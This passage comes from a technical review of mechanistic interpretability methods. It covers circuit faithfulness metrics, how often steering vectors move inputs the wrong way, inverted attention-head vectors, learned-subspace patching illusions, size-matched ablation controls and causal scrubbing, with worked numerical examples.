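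where *m* is the logit difference, *N* is the full model and ∅ is the model with every component replaced. A score of 0 means that the circuit recovers nothing, and 1 means that it matches the full model.

Mueller and colleagues noticed that researchers were using faithfulness both to find components that help with a task and to find all components that affect it. They therefore built two metrics that score a method on circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, and lower is better. CPR rewards a method for choosing supporting components, while CMD penalises a circuit that performs either worse or better than the model.

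*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) points out that CMD can penalize methods for including components with large negative effects, though in principle it should reward them. In an invented example, a model's four components contribute +4, −3, +2 and +2, for a total of 5. Two methods add the components in different orders, and each of the four steps counts equally in their scores.

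| Order | Faithfulness after 1, 2, 3 and 4 components | CPR (higher is better) | CMD (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest effect first: +4, −3, +2, +2 | 80%, 20%, 60%, 100% | 0.525 | 0.475 |
| Supporting components first: +4, +2, +2, −3 | 80%, 120%, 160%, 100% | 1.025 | 0.375 |

The first method correctly ranks the opposing component second by size, but it does worse on both metrics because including that component early makes the small circuits perform badly. Adding it third would give the best CMD, 0.325, because it would then offset the supporting components. CMD thus measures how closely each circuit's total matches the model's, not whether a method finds the components with the largest effects.

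Accurate measurements of individual components also don't guarantee a good circuit. For the Mary and John task, choosing connections by their exact patching effects gave an excellent CMD of 0.02 in GPT-2 small but a much worse 0.49 in Qwen-2.5-0.5B, where a gradient-based estimate of the same effects scored 0.01. Mueller and colleagues suggest this is because they used fewer examples for the exact measurements, which take more compute, and because the effect of ablating each connection alone may not predict the effect of ablating many together.

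CPR has no upper limit. In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) train a method to rank components by how well they preserve the answer in circuits of every size. Its average CPR on the benchmark's leaderboard was 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. Circuits that matched the full model at every size would score about 1. The method's circuits therefore had an average recovery more than five times the full model's, so they behaved very differently from the model.

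Arora and colleagues consider this a flaw in CPR, because very high scores at some circuit sizes can make up for poor ones at others. They add a metric based on the share of prompts on which the circuit scores the right answer above the wrong one, with more weight on small circuits. This share can't exceed 100%. But like the other metrics, the new metric gives one score for the whole circuit, so it can't show whether a method has identified the direction of each component's effect.

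### How often circuit roles get the direction wrong

None of these studies gives a sign-failure rate across published circuits, which is the share of proposed roles whose predicted direction was wrong. This rate can't be calculated from faithfulness scores, because errors about individual components can cancel out. Calculating it would require a list of the roles in each circuit, the predicted direction of each role's effect under a stated intervention, and measurements on inputs not used to assign the roles.

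The closest thing to a sign count is Ahmad and colleagues' test of the Mary and John circuit. If the negative and backup heads compensate for the name movers, their contributions should rise as the name movers' signal weakens, so the slope of contribution against signal should be negative. All nine heads tested had negative estimated slopes, but only six slopes were clearly different from zero. The heads belong to one circuit in one small model, and Wang and colleagues had chosen the backup heads because they compensated when the name movers were ablated. The result supports the proposed roles, but it is weak evidence of how often circuit claims in general get the direction right.

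## Steering vectors: detecting a concept and promoting it

Every steering vector comes with a directional prediction that adding it promotes a concept and subtracting it suppresses the concept. There are counts of how often these predictions are wrong, but nobody has counted this for circuit roles. A vector can have the wrong effect on average, or it can work on average but have the opposite effect on some inputs. Reversing the vector may fix a wrong average, but it can't make inputs that respond in opposite ways all respond as predicted.

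### How a difference of averages becomes a prediction

The usual method, contrastive activation addition (CAA), starts from questions with two possible answers, only one of which shows the target behaviour. Braun gives an example for short-sightedness, in which the model chooses between (A) $100 after a week and (B) $10 now. One copy of the prompt ends with the short-sighted answer "B" and the other with "A". The vector is the average difference between the activations at the answer letter in the two copies:

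*v* = (1/*N*) Σ [*a*(*x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ⁺) − *a*(*x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ⁻)].

Here *a* is the activation at a chosen layer, *x*ᵢ is a question, *y*ᵢ⁺ is the answer that shows the behaviour, and *y*ᵢ⁻ is the other answer. The result is the mean activation for answers that show the behaviour minus the mean for the other answers, so researchers call it a difference-of-means vector.

Because *v* points from the mean activation for answers that don't show the behaviour to the mean for answers that do, activations for answers that show it must lie further along *v* on average, at least in the training data. In that sense the vector always detects the concept. But the directional prediction also assumes that later layers will treat a shift along *v* as more of the concept.

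To test it, researchers add λ*v* to the activations on new questions that have no answer filled in. They then measure the logit of the answer that shows the behaviour minus the logit of the other answer. This difference should rise when λ is positive and fall when λ is negative.

### Inputs that move the wrong way

The idea of an anti-steerable input comes from Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They built vectors for 40 datasets in two chat models, Llama-2-7B and Qwen-1.5-14B, and steered each test question at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. For each question, they fitted a straight line to the output measure against strength. A question is anti-steerable if the slope is negative, which means that the vector had the opposite of its intended effect. The share of anti-steerable questions varied widely between datasets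 and reached almost half in several.

A vector that tracks something other than the concept could produce this pattern. Suppose a vector only promoted the letter "A". If the target answer is "A" on half of the questions and "B" on the rest, adding the vector would raise the output measure on the "A" questions and lower it on the "B" questions. Tan and colleagues found biases of this kind even though they had balanced the letters in the training data. On some datasets the models were easier to steer towards the target answer when it was "A", and on others when it was "B". "Yes" and "No" answers showed similar differences. These biases explained much of the variation between questions on some datasets but left most of it unexplained on others.

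*Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) studied 36 datasets of the same type in Llama-2-7B, using 250 questions to build each vector and 500 to test it. Steering moved the output measure in the wrong direction on about a third of all test questions, and the share in individual datasets ranged from 3% to 50%.

They also built the vectors from seven types of prompt, some of which added instructions or worked examples. Every type had a positive effect on average but moved a significant share of questions the wrong way. None was clearly better than the others, although vectors for the same dataset often pointed in quite different directions. Their cosine similarities ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means directions at right angles. The reliability of steering therefore seems to depend more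 on the behaviour than on the wording of the training prompts.

The two studies define "the wrong way" differently. Tan and colleagues use the slope across positive and negative strengths, while Braun and colleagues add the vector once, at a strength of 1. As in the steering tests by Guo and colleagues, a slope across symmetric strengths cancels curvature, so a question can have a positive slope even if adding the vector once moves it the wrong way. Braun and colleagues' count is more relevant to someone who only plans to add the vector. Neither study uses a band around zero, so some of the questions counted as moving the wrong way may have barely moved.

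### Agreement among the training examples

Braun and colleagues found that warning signs can be detected in the training data before anyone steers the model. For each training question, they calculated the cosine similarity between its activation difference and the finished vector. They call the average of these similarities directional agreement.

Two invented datasets with two questions each show what it measures.

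| Activation differences | Steering vector | Directional agreement |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) and (3, −1) | (3, 0) | 0.95 |
| (1, 3) and (1, −3) | (1, 0) | 0.32 |

In the second dataset, the average describes neither question well. Across the 36 real datasets, steering effects tended to be larger, and anti-steerable questions fewer, when agreement was higher. The same was true when the two kinds of answer were farther apart along the vector, relative to the spread within each kind.

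Agreement is linked to effect size partly because differences that disagree cancel, which makes the vector shorter. The vectors in the table have lengths of 3 and 1, although all four activation differences are equally long, so adding the second vector once changes the activations less. The shorter length doesn't explain the additional anti-steerable questions, however, because weakening a positive effect doesn't normally make it negative.

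A lack of training data is not a good explanation either. In his thesis, Braun compared vectors built from small samples with vectors built from 500 questions. With 150 questions, the cosine similarity was above 0.95 for most datasets, so more questions of the same kind would hardly change the vector. Braun suspects that a single direction is too simple to capture how the model represents many behaviours. This evidence is correlational and comes from one model and one type of question. Agreement also describes a whole dataset, so it can help predict that a vector will fail on many inputs, but not which ones.

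### Choosing a strength for each prompt

In *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference*, Becker, Chu and Lao (2026) tried to reduce the number of anti-steerable inputs by adjusting the steering strength to each prompt. They report an average direction accuracy (the share of prompts on which the logit difference moves as intended) of 74% over ten datasets, with a range of 65.7% to 77.6%.

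They report the scores for ordinary CAA only as differences from their own. Subtracting those differences gives CAA scores between 38% and 64.5%, averaging 49%. On five of the ten datasets, adding the vector moved most prompts the wrong way. This is much worse than Braun and colleagues' result, in which the vectors had the intended effect on about two thirds of questions.

The improvement is hard to interpret because the method draws five candidate strengths and measures how each one changes the logit difference before choosing one. If it chooses and scores on the same prompt, a correct direction partly results from having several tries. Five independent tries with a 50% chance each would succeed at least once 97% of the time. Five strengths of the same vector are far from independent, so the real advantage would be smaller. Becker and colleagues also give two accuracies for one dataset,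 72.6% in a table and 56.7% in the discussion.

### Vectors that are wrong on average

A vector that moves most prompts the wrong way might be useful with its sign reversed. In *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026) looked for vectors that detect a concept well but consistently suppress it when added. They studied five concepts (corrigibility, wealth-seeking, short-sightedness, refusal and truthfulness) in Gemma 3 12B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Olmo 3 7B. Each vector was a difference of means computed from the output of a single attention head.

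An inverted vector has to meet three conditions over the range of strengths at which the model still gives usable answers:

- It detects the concept. The measure is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen example with the concept lies further along the vector than one without it. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.
- It has a large effect in the wrong direction. The effect score is the highest average concept score at any strength of zero or below, minus the lowest at any strength of zero or above.
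- The effect is consistent. The rank correlation between the steering strength and the average concept score is strongly negative.

A regular vector meets the mirror image of the second and third conditions. The third condition is needed because the effect score can't be negative. Both ranges include a strength of zero, so the highest score in one range is always at least as large as the lowest in the other.

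One of the clearest cases is a wealth-seeking vector in Qwen. Its AUC was 0.97, so it separated the two kinds of answer almost perfectly, and someone relying on detection alone would have confidently predicted that steering with it would increase wealth-seeking. But the rank correlation was −1, so every increase in steering strength lowered the average wealth-seeking score. The effect score was 0.5.

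Torop and colleagues found their main examples by searching. In each of the 15 combinations of model and concept, they steered every head whose AUC passed a threshold (usually 0.85), using more than 40 strengths. For each combination, they kept the three vectors with the largest inverted effects and the three with the largest regular effects, then measured all 90 again on test questions. The 45 inverted vectors show that inversion occurs in all three models, but not how common it is, because the researchers selected equal numbers of inverted and regular vectors.

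A separate count gives a rate, but only for Gemma on multiple-choice questions. It covers every vector that passed the AUC threshold, pooled across the five concepts. The table shows how many of these vectors had a steady effect (an absolute rank correlation of at least 0.8) and an effect score above each of three minimums.

| Where the vector acts | Vectors tested | Type | Effect ≥ 0.1 | Effect ≥ 0.3 | Effect ≥ 0.5 |
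|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | 529 | Inverted | 85 | 42 | 21 |
| | | Regular | 95 | 52 | 32 |
| Layer outputs | 91 | Inverted | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| | | Regular | 13 | 9 | 8 |

At the lowest threshold, 85 of the 180 head vectors with a steady effect (47%) were inverted, so knowing that such a vector detected the concept barely helped predict which way it would steer. The other 349 head vectors had weak or unsteady effects. Inversion was rarer in the outputs of whole layers, where Tan and colleagues and Braun and colleagues add their vectors.

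### Reading the direction from later heads

Steering every head at every strength and grading the text takes a lot of compute, so Torop and colleagues looked for a way to predict the direction with less. They steer one head and measure the average shift in the activations of later heads that also detect the concept, each along its own difference-of-means vector. They divide each head's shift by the standard deviation of its activation's normal variation along that vector from question to question.

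Suppose a strength of +10 in the first head shifts a later head by −0.5 standard deviations, and a strength of −10 shifts it by +0.5. The slope is −1/20 = −0.05. Torop and colleagues average these slopes over all the later heads that detect the concept and call the result the spoof score. A negative score means that making the concept look present in the first head makes it look absent, on average, in the later ones.

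Predicting "inverted" whenever the score was negative was correct for 82% of the 90 selected vectors, compared with 50% for guessing. The score separated the two types even better among only the vectors with the strongest and steadiest effects. It requires no generated text because it is measured at the last token of the question. For one head in Gemma, the measurement took 74 seconds, while generating answers at the same 21 strengths would take an estimated hour.

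It isn't obvious why the score works so well. If many heads are inverted, some of the later heads must be too, and a positive shift in one of them would tend to suppress the concept. Torop and colleagues treat the score as a symptom of inversion, not an explanation of it.

### Correcting the sign

Inversion matters for methods that choose vectors by how well they detect a concept. Inference-time intervention (ITI) steers the heads with the highest AUCs and uses the same sign for all of them, so any inverted heads counteract the rest. Torop and colleagues modified ITI only by reversing the sign for every head with a negative spoof score. They then had the models answer open-ended questions and used another language model to grade how strongly the answers showed the concept.

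There were 30 experiments, one to promote and one to suppress each of the five concepts in each of the three models. The correction improved the result in 27 of them, by 0.9% to 138%. Those 27 included all 20 experiments in Gemma and Olmo and 7 of the 10 in Qwen.

A further test on refusal in Gemma helps explain the gain. If inverted heads only interfered, leaving them out would work as well as reversing them. Scores range from 1 to 4.

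| Method | Promoting refusal (higher is better) | Suppressing refusal (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 2.45 | 2.45 |
| ITI | 2.48 | 2.46 |
| ITI without the inverted heads | 2.73 | 2.26 |
| ITI with the inverted heads reversed | 3.18 | 2.15 |

Leaving the inverted heads out of ITI helped, and reversing them helped more, so these heads influence refusal. Ordinary ITI had almost no effect, and that result alone could easily have led someone to conclude that the heads have little to do with refusal.

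Refusal in Qwen is a counterexample. The unsteered score was 2.66, and the corrected method gave 2.64 when used to promote refusal and 2.72 when used to suppress it. Both changes are in the wrong direction, though small enough to be noise. Uncorrected ITI did suppress refusal, lowering the score to 2.21. The spoof score misclassified 18% of the selected vectors, so the correction may have reversed some heads that already pointed the right way.

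### A preregistered test on plus and minus signs

Torop and colleagues predicted the direction of vectors from measurements on the same models. Agarwal and colleagues' November 2026 study is stricter because they registered their predictions in advance. The "sign errors" in that study are the models' plus-or-minus mistakes in mathematics, not wrong directional predictions.

The six predictions for each model were:

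1. The model settles on the sign in its late layers.
2. The layers named in advance push towards the sign that the model writes.
3. Cases with a written minus and cases with a written plus fall on the registered sides of one direction in the activations.
4. Removing the sign signal from those layers weakens the written sign.
5. The signal also affects correct answers in a registered way.
6. Steering against the written sign flips it in some cases, while a random direction of the same size does not.

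The details and pass marks differed between models. For Phi-4, the third prediction compared ablations, and the last three predicted little or no effect.

| Prediction | Gemma-3-27B | Mistral-Small-24B | Phi-4 | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen-2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Late layers | Near miss | Near miss | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 2. Named layers | Near miss | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 3. One direction | Near miss | Pass | Pass | Pass | Miss |
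| 4. Removal | Near miss | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 5. Correct answers | Not scored | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 6. Steering | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Passed | 1 of 5 | 5 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 |

Of the 29 checks, 23 passed, but this total does not measure sign agreement because nearly half of the checks involved no intervention. Of the 15 that involved one, 14 passed. The exception was Gemma's removal test, where the effect had the right direction but was too small. Agarwal and colleagues added the steering test for Llama after registration and label it exploratory.

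The labels can also hide a wrong direction. On the third prediction, the minus and plus cases came out in the reverse of the registered order for both Gemma and Qwen at the main layers tested. The scorecard lists Gemma, which had the right order at one other layer, as a near miss and Qwen as a miss.

The steering tests used a direction based on the model's output weights rather than a difference of means. If a layer's output has a component *c* along this direction, a dose of α changes it to (1 − α)*c*. A dose of 1 removes the component, and the dose of 3 in the table below reverses and doubles it. The results are for new determinant problems.

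| Model | Average change in the written sign's lead (logits) | Signs flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | −3.3 | 18 of 66 (27%) |
| Mistral-Small-24B | −5.5 | 46 of 80 (58%) |
| Phi-4 | −8.0 | 6 of 145 (4%) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −7.2 | 71 of 163 (44%) |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | −8.1 | 6 of 25 (24%) |

The average effect was in the intended direction in all five models, but the share of signs that flipped ranged from 4% to 58%. Phi-4 passed because the prediction for it was that at most 10% would flip, while the prediction for Mistral-Small was at least 20%. The average shift was larger in Phi-4 than in Mistral-Small, but most of Phi-4's unusually large leads did not reverse.

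### What a reversed sign repairs

If a vector steers backwards, a researcher can subtract it instead of adding it, but this is legitimate only if they choose the sign before seeing the final data. Agarwal and colleagues used the opposite sign convention for Mistral-Small, expecting minus cases to score higher than plus cases, and counted the result as a pass because they had fixed that convention on earlier data. Qwen's reversal appeared only in the final data, so they counted it as a miss.

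If a researcher may choose the sign after seeing the result, any vector with a nonzero average effect will pass, so passing shows only that the vector has some effect. If the researcher instead chooses the sign on one set of questions and tests it on another, a worthless vector can fail. Torop and colleagues did this, setting the signs on validation questions and grading the answers to separate test questions. Their results are good evidence that the spoof score can improve steering.

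Steering vectors that work only when reversed are weaker evidence for the hypothesis that led someone to try them, which was that the model uses this direction to express the concept. A backwards effect counts against that hypothesis even if the reversed vector is useful. Some methods leave the sign open. Principal component analysis, for example, finds the line along which activations vary most, but either end of the line could be "positive", so choosing an end is part of building the vector. A difference of means has a definite sign, so having to reverse it contradicts the reason for expecting it to work.

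The head might instead detect the concept and suppress it, much as head 10.7 in GPT-2 small detects a repeated word and makes it less likely. The new directional prediction is then that ablating the head on inputs where the concept is present should make the model express it more. Alternatively, the head may not suppress the concept in ordinary use, and the backwards effect may appear only because steering pushes the head's output outside its normal range. Ablation could help distinguish these explanations, but steering with the reversed vector can't, because it should work under both.

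Reversing a vector that fails on a third of inputs would make it fail on roughly two thirds, so anti-steerable inputs need a different remedy. A researcher would have to predict the right sign for each input. If the letter of the target answer always predicted the sign, choosing the sign by letter would make the vector work on every input. It would also be strong evidence that the vector had been tracking the letter and not the concept.

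## What a correct direction leaves undecided

A hypothesis can predict the direction of an effect correctly and still be wrong about the model. A different mechanism may imply the same direction, or any disturbance of the same size may have had the same effect. Sometimes the intervention creates an effect that the model never produces on its own. Checking for these problems requires measuring more than the direction, which is worthwhile only if the prediction came from the hypothesis. Integrated-gradients predictions don't meet this condition because they match by construction.

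### Sums, products and maxima

Suppose two heads send signals *a* and *b* to a later part of the model. Both signals equal 1, and ablating a head sets its signal to 0. The output measure might be the sum of the signals, so that each head contributes separately, or their product, so that neither head has any effect without the other. It might also be the larger of the two, so that either head alone is enough to produce the full output.

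| Output measure | Intact | One head ablated | Both ablated | Joint effect minus the sum of the separate effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* + *b* | 2 | 1 | 0 | −2 − (−2) = 0 |
| *a* × *b* | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 − (−2) = +1 |
| *a* × *b* + 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | −1 − (−2) = +1 |
| max(*a*, *b*) | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 − 0 = −1 |

A prediction that ablating either head lowers the measure would be correct for both the sum and the product. The measure also falls by the same amount in both cases, from 2 to 1 for the sum and from 1 to 0 for the product. The percentage fall differs, at 50% for the sum and 100% for the product, but percentages depend on where zero is. If another part of the model adds 1 to the product, ablating either head takes the measure from 2 to 1, as it does for the sum. Only ablating both heads then distinguishes the two mechanisms.

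The last column gives the interaction between the heads, which is zero when their contributions are additive, positive when they depend on each other, and negative when one can compensate for the other. The maximum is fully redundant, so nothing changes until both heads are removed.

An interaction depends on the scale of the output measure, unlike the direction of an effect. Suppose each head adds 1 to the logit difference and nothing else contributes. In logits, the interaction is zero. But each head multiplies the odds by *e*, so removing one head lowers the odds from 7.4 to 2.7, and removing both lowers them to 1. In odds, the interaction is therefore about +3. A hypothesis that two contributions "add up" must include the scale on which they do.

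Once a researcher has ablated two heads separately, ablating them together takes one more run per prompt. Testing every pair takes many more runs, since the 26 heads of the Mary and John circuit form 325 pairs. It makes sense to start with the pairs for which rival hypotheses lead to different predictions.

### Damage from any disturbance

Ablating a component may lower accuracy just because the model is sensitive to any change at that point. In *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, Kousar and Zia (2026) tested for this in a family of image classifiers. These models contain attention blocks and Mamba blocks, which process image patches in sequence.

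Kousar and Zia replaced one block's output with its average over 256 images and measured accuracy on 50,000 images. This amounts to adding a vector, the average output minus the actual output, to the residual stream. For comparison, they added the same vector with its entries shuffled. The shuffled vector has the same length and is added at the same place, but is unrelated to what the block computed. They averaged the results over ten shuffles for each block.

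In MambaVision-T, the smallest of the three models, ablating any one of the 12 blocks lowered accuracy, by between 0.08 and 1.13 percentage points, so the prediction that each block helps would have been right every time. But after a correction for the number of blocks, only one ablation lowered accuracy significantly more than its shuffled version did, by 0.23 points against 0.04. Ablating the block that would rank first by damage lowered accuracy by 1.13 points, slightly less than the 1.29 points for its shuffled version.

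| Model | Blocks | Average effect on accuracy (points) | Ablation significantly worse than shuffled version | Shuffled version significantly worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MambaVision-T | 12 | 0.34 | 1 | 0 |
| MambaVision-S | 12 | 0.21 | 1 | 1 |
| MambaVision-B | 15 | 0.11 | 1 | 0 |
| Swin-T | 12 | 1.66 | 6 | 2 |
| DeiT-Small | 12 | 2.10 | 5 | 2 |

The last two models contain only attention blocks, and their results show that the test can detect effects that depend on what a block computes. Even in these models, about half of the blocks did not do significantly more damage than a random disturbance.

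A shuffled vector can do more harm than the real one because shuffling may put large values where the model normally has small ones. In the first layer of DeiT-Small, the shuffled versions caused a 10.1-point drop, while the ablation caused a drop of only 1.4. Kousar and Zia therefore tried a second control on MambaVision-T, flipping the signs of randomly chosen entries without changing their sizes. Two of the 12 ablations did significantly more damage than this control.

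MambaVision's blocks also do little damage, so any difference can only be small. The share of the damage that depended on a block's content was 20% in MambaVision-T, close to Swin-T's 24% but far below DeiT-Small's 91%.

A block can fail the test and still compute something useful. Ablating all six attention blocks of MambaVision-T together lowered performance by 20.6 points, while putting shuffled vectors in the same six places lowered it by 7.8, even when the blocks in each stage of the network shared a shuffle so that their disturbances still lined up. The blocks' computations clearly matter, but other blocks can largely make up for the loss of any one.

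Joint ablations need the same control. In MambaVision-T, ablating both blocks did significantly more damage than the sum of their separate effects for nine of the 66 pairs, which looks like the pattern expected from a maximum. Kousar and Zia checked the four strongest pairs with shuffled vectors, using one shuffle for both blocks. In three of the four, the shuffled vectors produced about as much extra damage as the real ablations, so the interaction in those pairs came mostly from the size of the change to the activations.

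Each shuffle requires one more run over the test images. A run takes about two minutes for MambaVision-T, so ten shuffles for all 12 blocks take about four hours. Using only one shuffle would be faster but could mislead. In MambaVision-B, three blocks seemed to do more damage than a single shuffled version, but with ten shuffles the difference shrank and was no longer significant.

### Effects that the intervention creates

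Some methods learn which part of an activation to patch. Distributed alignment search (DAS), for example, uses pairs of inputs to train a direction in activation space. The patch replaces only the activation's component along that direction, and training optimizes the direction so that the patch changes the output as the hypothesis predicts. An effect with the predicted sign is then weak evidence for the hypothesis, because the direction was trained to produce it.

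*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that such a patch can work through a route the model does not normally use. In the paper's toy network, an input *x* produces three hidden values, (*x*, 0, *x*), and the output is twice the second value plus the third, which equals *x*. The first value does not affect the output and the second is always zero, so the input reaches the output only through the third.

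We can also patch a run on *x* = 1 with the activation from *x* = 5, but only along the direction that combines the first two values equally. The first value differs by 4 between the runs, and the patch adds half of this difference to each of the first two values. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Replacing only the third value would give the same output, but this patch doesn't change the third value. Makelov and colleagues call the second value a dormant pathway, because it can affect the output but no input activates it.

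They found a similar case in GPT-2 small on the Mary and John task. They trained a direction among the neurons of the MLP block in layer 8 to carry the order of the two names, although earlier work had found no significant contribution from that block. Patching in the value along this direction from a sentence with the names swapped lowered the logit difference by 46.7% on average, as intended, but patching all the neurons in the block raised it by 8%.

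Makelov and colleagues propose a check that removes the part of the learned direction that cannot affect the output. The block has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream of 768 dimensions, so its output weights ignore at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity. With that part removed, the patch lowered the logit difference by only 13.5%. A direction trained in the residual stream, which they consider genuine, kept most of its effect (127.5%, down from 140.7%). The check takes a matrix calculation and one more patched run per pair of inputs.

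Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that activations usually vary partly along dimensions that later layers ignore, so a good direction can fail the check. Their example is the third hidden value in the toy network, which Makelov and colleagues regard as the true carrier of the input. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), splits into an ignored part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with this remainder gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, only 20% of the intended change.

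That figure comes from using a vector shorter than 1. Patching along a direction normally requires a vector of length 1, and when the remainder is rescaled to that length, it gives the full output of 5. But the toy network is a poor test of the check with or without rescaling, because its output depends on only one direction in the hidden layer and every remainder lies along it. The misleading direction also gives 5 with rescaling, and without rescaling it keeps 40% of its effect, more than the genuine one does.

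Wu and colleagues also note that the learned MLP direction made GPT-2 prefer the other name in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find any structure. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components share this signal, so one of them can be important without changing the preferred name. The two sides would judge the same experiment differently, because nearly halving the logit difference is a success if the effect only has to go in the predicted direction, but a failure if the model has to switch names.

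Patching the whole activation at the same place is a simpler comparison because it needs no training and transfers whatever the model computed there. *Whose Effect Is It?* explains why patching along a learned direction can have a larger effect than patching the whole activation. Let Δ be the difference between the two activations and *w* the slope of the output measure. For small changes, patching the whole activation has an effect of *w* · Δ, and patching along a direction *d* of length 1 has an effect of (*d* · Δ)(*d* · *w*). If Δ = (1, 0) and *w* = (0, 1), patching the whole activation has no effect, but patching along the direction halfway between them has an effect of 0.707 × 0.707 = 0.5.

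The paper compared the two kinds of patch in six small language models, at 18,221 combinations of task, layer and part of the sentence. DAS had a significantly larger effect than the whole patch at 16,489 of them. A more serious problem for a test of direction is that at 4,630 combinations the whole patch had no clear effect in the intended direction, even when combined with a patch to another part of the sentence, while DAS did at 4,300 of these (93%). Most of the effects were small, with a median of 4% of the effect of switching the entire input, but a sign test would count them all as successes.

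In layer 10 of Qwen2.5-0.5B, for example, patching the learned direction at the word "cherished" in a movie review had 86% of the effect of switching the entire input, while patching the whole activation there had about 10%. The 86% fell to 9% when the researchers held all later attention weights at their original values, so the learned direction had worked mainly by changing how much later positions attended to the word. Across the models, DAS trained to match the effect of patching the whole activation came close to that effect, so the excess came largely from the training goal.

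It takes at most five patched runs per pair of inputs to measure the whole patch, with and without another part of the sentence, and to repeat the learned patch with attention held fixed. Comparing the learned patch with the whole patch can still miss a misleading direction. In the toy network, the direction through the dormant pathway has exactly the same effect as the whole patch. Conversely, the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues consider genuine has a larger effect than the whole patch, 140.7% against 123.6%. The comparison shows whether the model passes a signal through the patched location, but not which direction carries it.

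### Effects that do not depend on the claimed information

Even when the model passes a signal through a component, the signal may not be the one described in the hypothesis. Eftekharizadeh gave models multiple-choice questions with a sentence saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. This made three models pick that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often. Three kinds of test each suggested that the models' later explanations used this information.

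The first looked for a small set of components that carried most of the sentence's effect on the explanation. On one set of questions, the top components recovered 2.42 times as much of the effect as random components of the same kinds. On a separate set, the ratio was 1.85 and the effect was 0.57 times its spread. The rules required at least 2.0 for both, so the result failed a check of whether the measurement was precise enough to interpret. The ratio of 2.42 was therefore not good evidence that the components had information about the expert's choice, though the failure doesn't show that they lacked it.

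The second test checked the information itself. Eftekharizadeh patched activations from the run in which the model answered into the run in which it explained, which moved the output measure by 0.194. Activations from a run in which the expert had chosen a different option moved it by 0.189, so almost any activations from the answering run would apparently have done the same. In a version that controlled for prompt length, the difference between the two sources was −0.0017 (95% interval −0.041 to 0.022).

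For the third test, Eftekharizadeh fitted directions that predict which option the expert chose. In Llama-3.2-3B, these directions predicted the choice accurately (*R*² = 0.95 on new questions), and erasing them shifted the explanation's next-token probabilities the predicted way. The shift was only 0.28% as large as the shift from changing the expert's choice in the prompt, but it was reliably larger than the shift from erasing random directions with a realistic spread.

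The result passed the control with random directions but failed a stricter one. Eftekharizadeh repeated the fitting with the option labels scrambled, so that the directions contained no information about the expert's choice. Erasing these directions still reproduced 61–76% of the effect, although the rules required the share to be clearly below 50%. The edits were similar in size, so size does not explain the failure.

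One more model, Llama-3.2-1B, passed when Eftekharizadeh replaced the component along the fitted direction instead of erasing it. But those edits were about three times as large as the edits for scrambled labels and twelve times as large as those for random directions, so the model may have passed because of the size of the edits. The design also kept the model's answer fixed while changing the expert's choice, so the expert agreed with the answer in one condition and disagreed in the other. An effect could therefore come from the agreement rather than from the option the expert named.

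These controls take fairly little compute. Patching from a second source adds one run per prompt. Scrambling the labels reuses the recorded activations, so it requires only a new fit and another set of interventions. The size of each edit is simple to calculate. The controls also matter for steering vectors, where a vector built from scrambled labels would show how much of the effect comes from the method.

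### Causal scrubbing

The tests above examine one claim at a time. Causal scrubbing, introduced in Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), tests a whole hypothesis. The researcher writes the hypothesis as a diagram of steps, matches each step to a part of the model, and then makes many replacements that should not matter if the hypothesis is true.

Suppose the input is three numbers. The hypothesis is that part A of the model checks whether the first number is greater than 3, part B checks whether the second is, and part D checks whether at least one of them is. Everything else is supposedly irrelevant. The procedure then works backwards from the output:

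1. Choose a reference input, such as (5, 6, 7).
2. For each part in the diagram, randomly choose an input on which its step gives the same result. Part A can use (8, 0, 4), because 8 is also greater than 3.
3. For parts that the hypothesis calls irrelevant, use any randomly chosen input.
4. Do the same for everything that feeds into the parts in the diagram, and calculate the output with all the replacements in place.

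If the hypothesis is correct, the average loss should hardly change. A score of 100% means the loss stayed the same, and 0% means it rose to the level obtained by shuffling the correct answers among the inputs.

Induction heads, which help a model continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text, show how much a directional test can leave out. Anthropic found that removing these heads made models worse at learning from context, as the usual account predicts. But when Redwood Research tested a simple version of that account on a two-layer model, the simple version recovered only 35% of the model's performance. Letting the heads compare three consecutive tokens instead of one, along with other additions, raised this to 86%. In a model that checks whether parentheses balance, two partial hypotheses scored 88% and 84%, while a more detailed hypothesis that combined them scored 72%.

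The replacements come from real inputs because zeros and averages can mislead. The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* describes a hypothetical model, trained with dropout, that normally uses modules 1 and 2 but switches to module 3 when module 2 outputs zero. Setting that output to zero would activate module 3 and make module 2 look irrelevant. Replacing it with module 2's output on another input would not activate module 3, so performance would fall.

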